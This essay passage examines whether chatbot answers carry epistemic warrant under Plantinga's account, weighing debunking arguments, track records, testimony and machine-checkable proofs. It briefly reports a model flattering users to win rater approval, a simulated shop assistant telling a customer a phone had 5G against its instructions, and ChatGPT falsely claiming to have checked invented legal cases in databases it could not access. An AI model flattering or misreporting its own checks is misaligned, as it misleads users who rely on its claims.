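Different objectives govern a mixed model's answers to different questions, so we have to apply the conditions for warrant to each claim separately. Plantinga's account allows this because it requires only that the faculties involved in a particular belief work properly. A person who can't hear high notes can still learn a lot by ear. In the reply about the business plan, the sums can have warrant even if the compliment has none.

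Warrant is less clear when two objectives contribute to the same answer. Suppose that text prediction leaves the log-odds of a true answer at −0.5, so that the model gives it 38% of the time, and that approval adds 1 because raters find that answer pleasant. The model now gives the true answer 62% of the time, but it favors that answer over the false one only because raters like it. If a checker had also added 2, the true answer would have been well ahead even without approval. Approval seems to undermine warrant when the true answer would have lost without it, and to do little harm otherwise. Plantinga raises the same question about a belief that rests on two mechanisms, only one of which works properly, but does not answer it.

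### The debunking argument

Most users never work through these conditions. They learn roughly how chatbots are trained and wonder whether to stop believing their answers. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* gives one version of this worry, that nothing in text prediction checks whether the text is true. DeVilling gives another, that training on rater approval rewards the impression of reliability.

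Plantinga takes from the philosopher John Pollock a distinction between two kinds of defeater, or reason to give up a belief. Suppose a visitor to a factory sees red objects on an assembly line and believes they are red. Learning that they are really white would rebut the belief. Learning that a red lamp is shining on them would undercut it, because the objects may still be red, but looking red is no longer a reason to think so. According to the debunking argument, likelihood and approval work like the lamp, because a chatbot would have told the user the same thing whether or not it was true, and so its statement is no reason to believe it.

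Bayes' rule shows how much depends on "the same thing whether or not it was true". If $T$ means that a claim is true, $F$ that it is false and $A$ that the model asserts it, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(F \mid A)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid F)}$$

The argument holds fully when the last fraction is 1. Suppose that 30% of business plans succeed, and that a model describes as promising 90% of the plans that will succeed and 80% of those that will fail. The fraction is 90/80, or 1.125, so a user who hears that a plan is promising can raise their estimate of its chance of success from 30% to about 33%. Suppose the same model confirms 98% of correct totals and 2% of incorrect ones. The fraction is 98/2, or 49, so a user who was evenly unsure of a total can be 98% sure after the model confirms it. A user who knows only the training objective can't tell which of these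 cases they are in.

One reply is that the stand-in for truth may track it closely in a given domain. Likelihood tracks the truth about capital cities because the facts reach the people who write about them, and approval tracks it where raters know the answer. Wingard (2002), in *Reliability in Plantinga's Account of Epistemic Warrant*, argues that a faculty can hardly be reliable unless the facts that make its beliefs true play a significant part in causing them, though he doubts that any version of the reliability condition will make Plantinga's account work. The fact that Paris is the capital of France helps cause what people write about it, but the future success or failure of an untried business cannot have influenced anyone's rating of a prediction about it.

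This reply defeats the defeater, as learning that the red lamp was switched off would. But the user needs some reason to believe that people who write about the domain get it right. Knowing that encyclopedias are accurate on capitals is such a reason. A user who asks about a rare disease may have none, and then the debunking argument keeps much of its force.

The other reply is that nobody needs to know how a source works if it has a good track record. Plantinga discusses Geoffrey, a blind man invented by his critic William Hasker. A random mutation has given Geoffrey a magnetic sense of where he is, which is not part of the human design plan. Plantinga first suggests that Geoffrey can still know where he is by induction, because he has learned from other people that these impressions match his location. About the first few uses of the sense, Plantinga says that in one way Geoffrey knows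 and in another he doesn't. Users could also learn by induction to rely on a chatbot, even one trained only to predict text.

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus doubts that these objectives can confer warrant. He argues that a single accuracy figure means little because accuracy depends on the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the prompt. Developers also keep changing their systems. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer.

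The objection rules out a general track record but not a narrow one. Suppose a tester checks one fixed version of a model on 100 randomly chosen questions about drug doses, and it answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate on such questions were above 3%, the chance of that result would be less than 5%. This supports trusting its next answer about a dose. But if a fifth of patients' questions are of some other kind, the model could get all of those wrong, and its overall error rate could be about 22% despite this result. The tester must also check the answers against something other than users' satisfaction, or the record will have the same bias as the training.

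Many questions have no available answer to check against. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a way to test a single recommendation in such cases. A certificate with four tiers of tests indicates whether the recommendation is unsupported in the user's situation, supported only under some ways of filling in the details, supported under all of them, or supported in other situations too. This could expose advice that changes for no good reason. It seems less suited to exposing a shared mistake, because a model that has learned the knuckle myth thoroughly may repeat it in every version of the question. Reynolds similarly argues that sampling many answers and favouring the one on which they agree adds coherence but no new access to the facts.

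### The model, the assertion and the user

So far "warrant" has covered a state of the model, the assertion it produces and the belief that a user forms, and one of these can be warranted when another is not. In the simulated shop, the assistant's instructions listed a phone as lacking 5G, but the assistant told the customer that the phone had it. If the assistant had a belief about the phone, that belief may have been true and well supported even though the assertion was false and unsupported.

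Whether a model has beliefs is disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many accounts of belief imply that language agents can have them. In these agents, ordinary English sentences function as beliefs and desires, and one can predict the agents' behaviour from them. Magnus holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, and so have neither knowledge nor sincerity.

If a model has something like beliefs, its training may determine the standards they should meet. One possible standard is that its degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability, so that 70% confidence in a claim goes with 30% confidence in its denial. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this standard doesn't always apply to a model that only predicts text, but does apply to one fine-tuned for truthfulness, as it does to people, because incoherent confidence is a defect in anything that aims at truth. Meeting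 the standard wouldn't give the model warrant, because someone can coherently be 99% sure of the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and 1% sure of its denial.

Knowledge may also require reasons that the knower can appreciate. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist standard for knowledge but not this internalist one, which it regards as the hallmark of human knowledge. *Proper Function and the Conditions for Warrant* recounts a related objection to Plantinga from Laurence BonJour, who suggested that proper function might be enough for animal knowledge but that distinctively human knowledge also needs a justification. On that view, a model could satisfy all of Plantinga's conditions and still have only the kind of knowledge that animals have.

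A user's belief can be warranted even if the model's states are not. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the extreme position that a chatbot's output has no meaning because no intentions lie behind it. They compare it to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell an English sentence. Yet they accept that people gain knowledge from chatbots. A user who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal rather than the sports equipment, and so learns something true. Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that this can't be testimony, and they leave open how it works.

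Whether a chatbot's claim gives the user warrant depends on whether the user treats the chatbot as a witness or as an instrument. A user who treats it as a witness believes the claim because the chatbot made it. Plantinga holds that, in the central cases, testimony gives a hearer warrant only if the speaker believes the claim and has warrant for it. A model without beliefs has no warrant to pass on, and a model that makes a claim to flatter the user has none to pass on for that claim. If the user treats the chatbot as an instrument, like a thermometer, it needs no beliefs, but the user's belief must rest on grounds for thinking that such outputs are usually right.

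Whether someone gains knowledge from a model's answer can therefore depend on why they believe it. A pharmacist who has seen the model's test results on drug doses can know the dose from its answer, whereas a patient who believes the same answer because it sounds authoritative may have a true belief without knowing the dose.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people ordinarily treat chatbots as witnesses by default, and that the design encourages this through first-person language, apologies and corrections. People argue with chatbots and get annoyed when one evades a question. Magnus describes a 2023 case in which a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. Asking a witness whether they are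 sure is a sensible test of sincerity. The equivalent test for an instrument is to compare its reading with another source, which here meant looking up the cases.

### Checking the output itself

If somebody looks up a case that a chatbot cited and finds it, their reason to believe the case exists no longer depends on how the chatbot was trained. Mathematical proofs are the purest example, because they contain everything needed to check them.

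Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI that month, that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two large $n$-by-$n$ matrices (tables of numbers) grows roughly as $n^{2.25}$, even with the best possible method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model trained to match what experts wrote, or to win their approval, would have leaned towards the wrong answer. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

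The proof would be equally good if it had come from a model trained to flatter people, or from Swampman. Someone who believes the result because Lean accepted the proof is using Lean as an instrument, and Lean has the features Plantinga requires, since people designed it to accept only valid proofs and it does so very reliably. The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the English one, but this is much easier than following the whole proof. The proof's warrant for readers comes from these checks, even though training enabled the model to find the proof.

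The Jacobian conjecture illustrates the same division without any special software. It concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point of a space to some point of the same space. One such rule moves $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks the space near each point, and for this rule it is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial rule, which moves $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2, y)$, undoes this rule. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial rule's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial rule can undo it.

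In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discusses a counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check it by multiplying out the determinant to see that everything except a constant cancels, and then confirming that the polynomial map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A reader who does the algebra doesn't need to know whether Fable has beliefs, what its raters liked or how often it is right. But the algebra doesn't support Fable's answers to other questions, such as who first proposed the conjecture. For that, the reader needs Fable's track record on such questions or a book on the history of mathematics.
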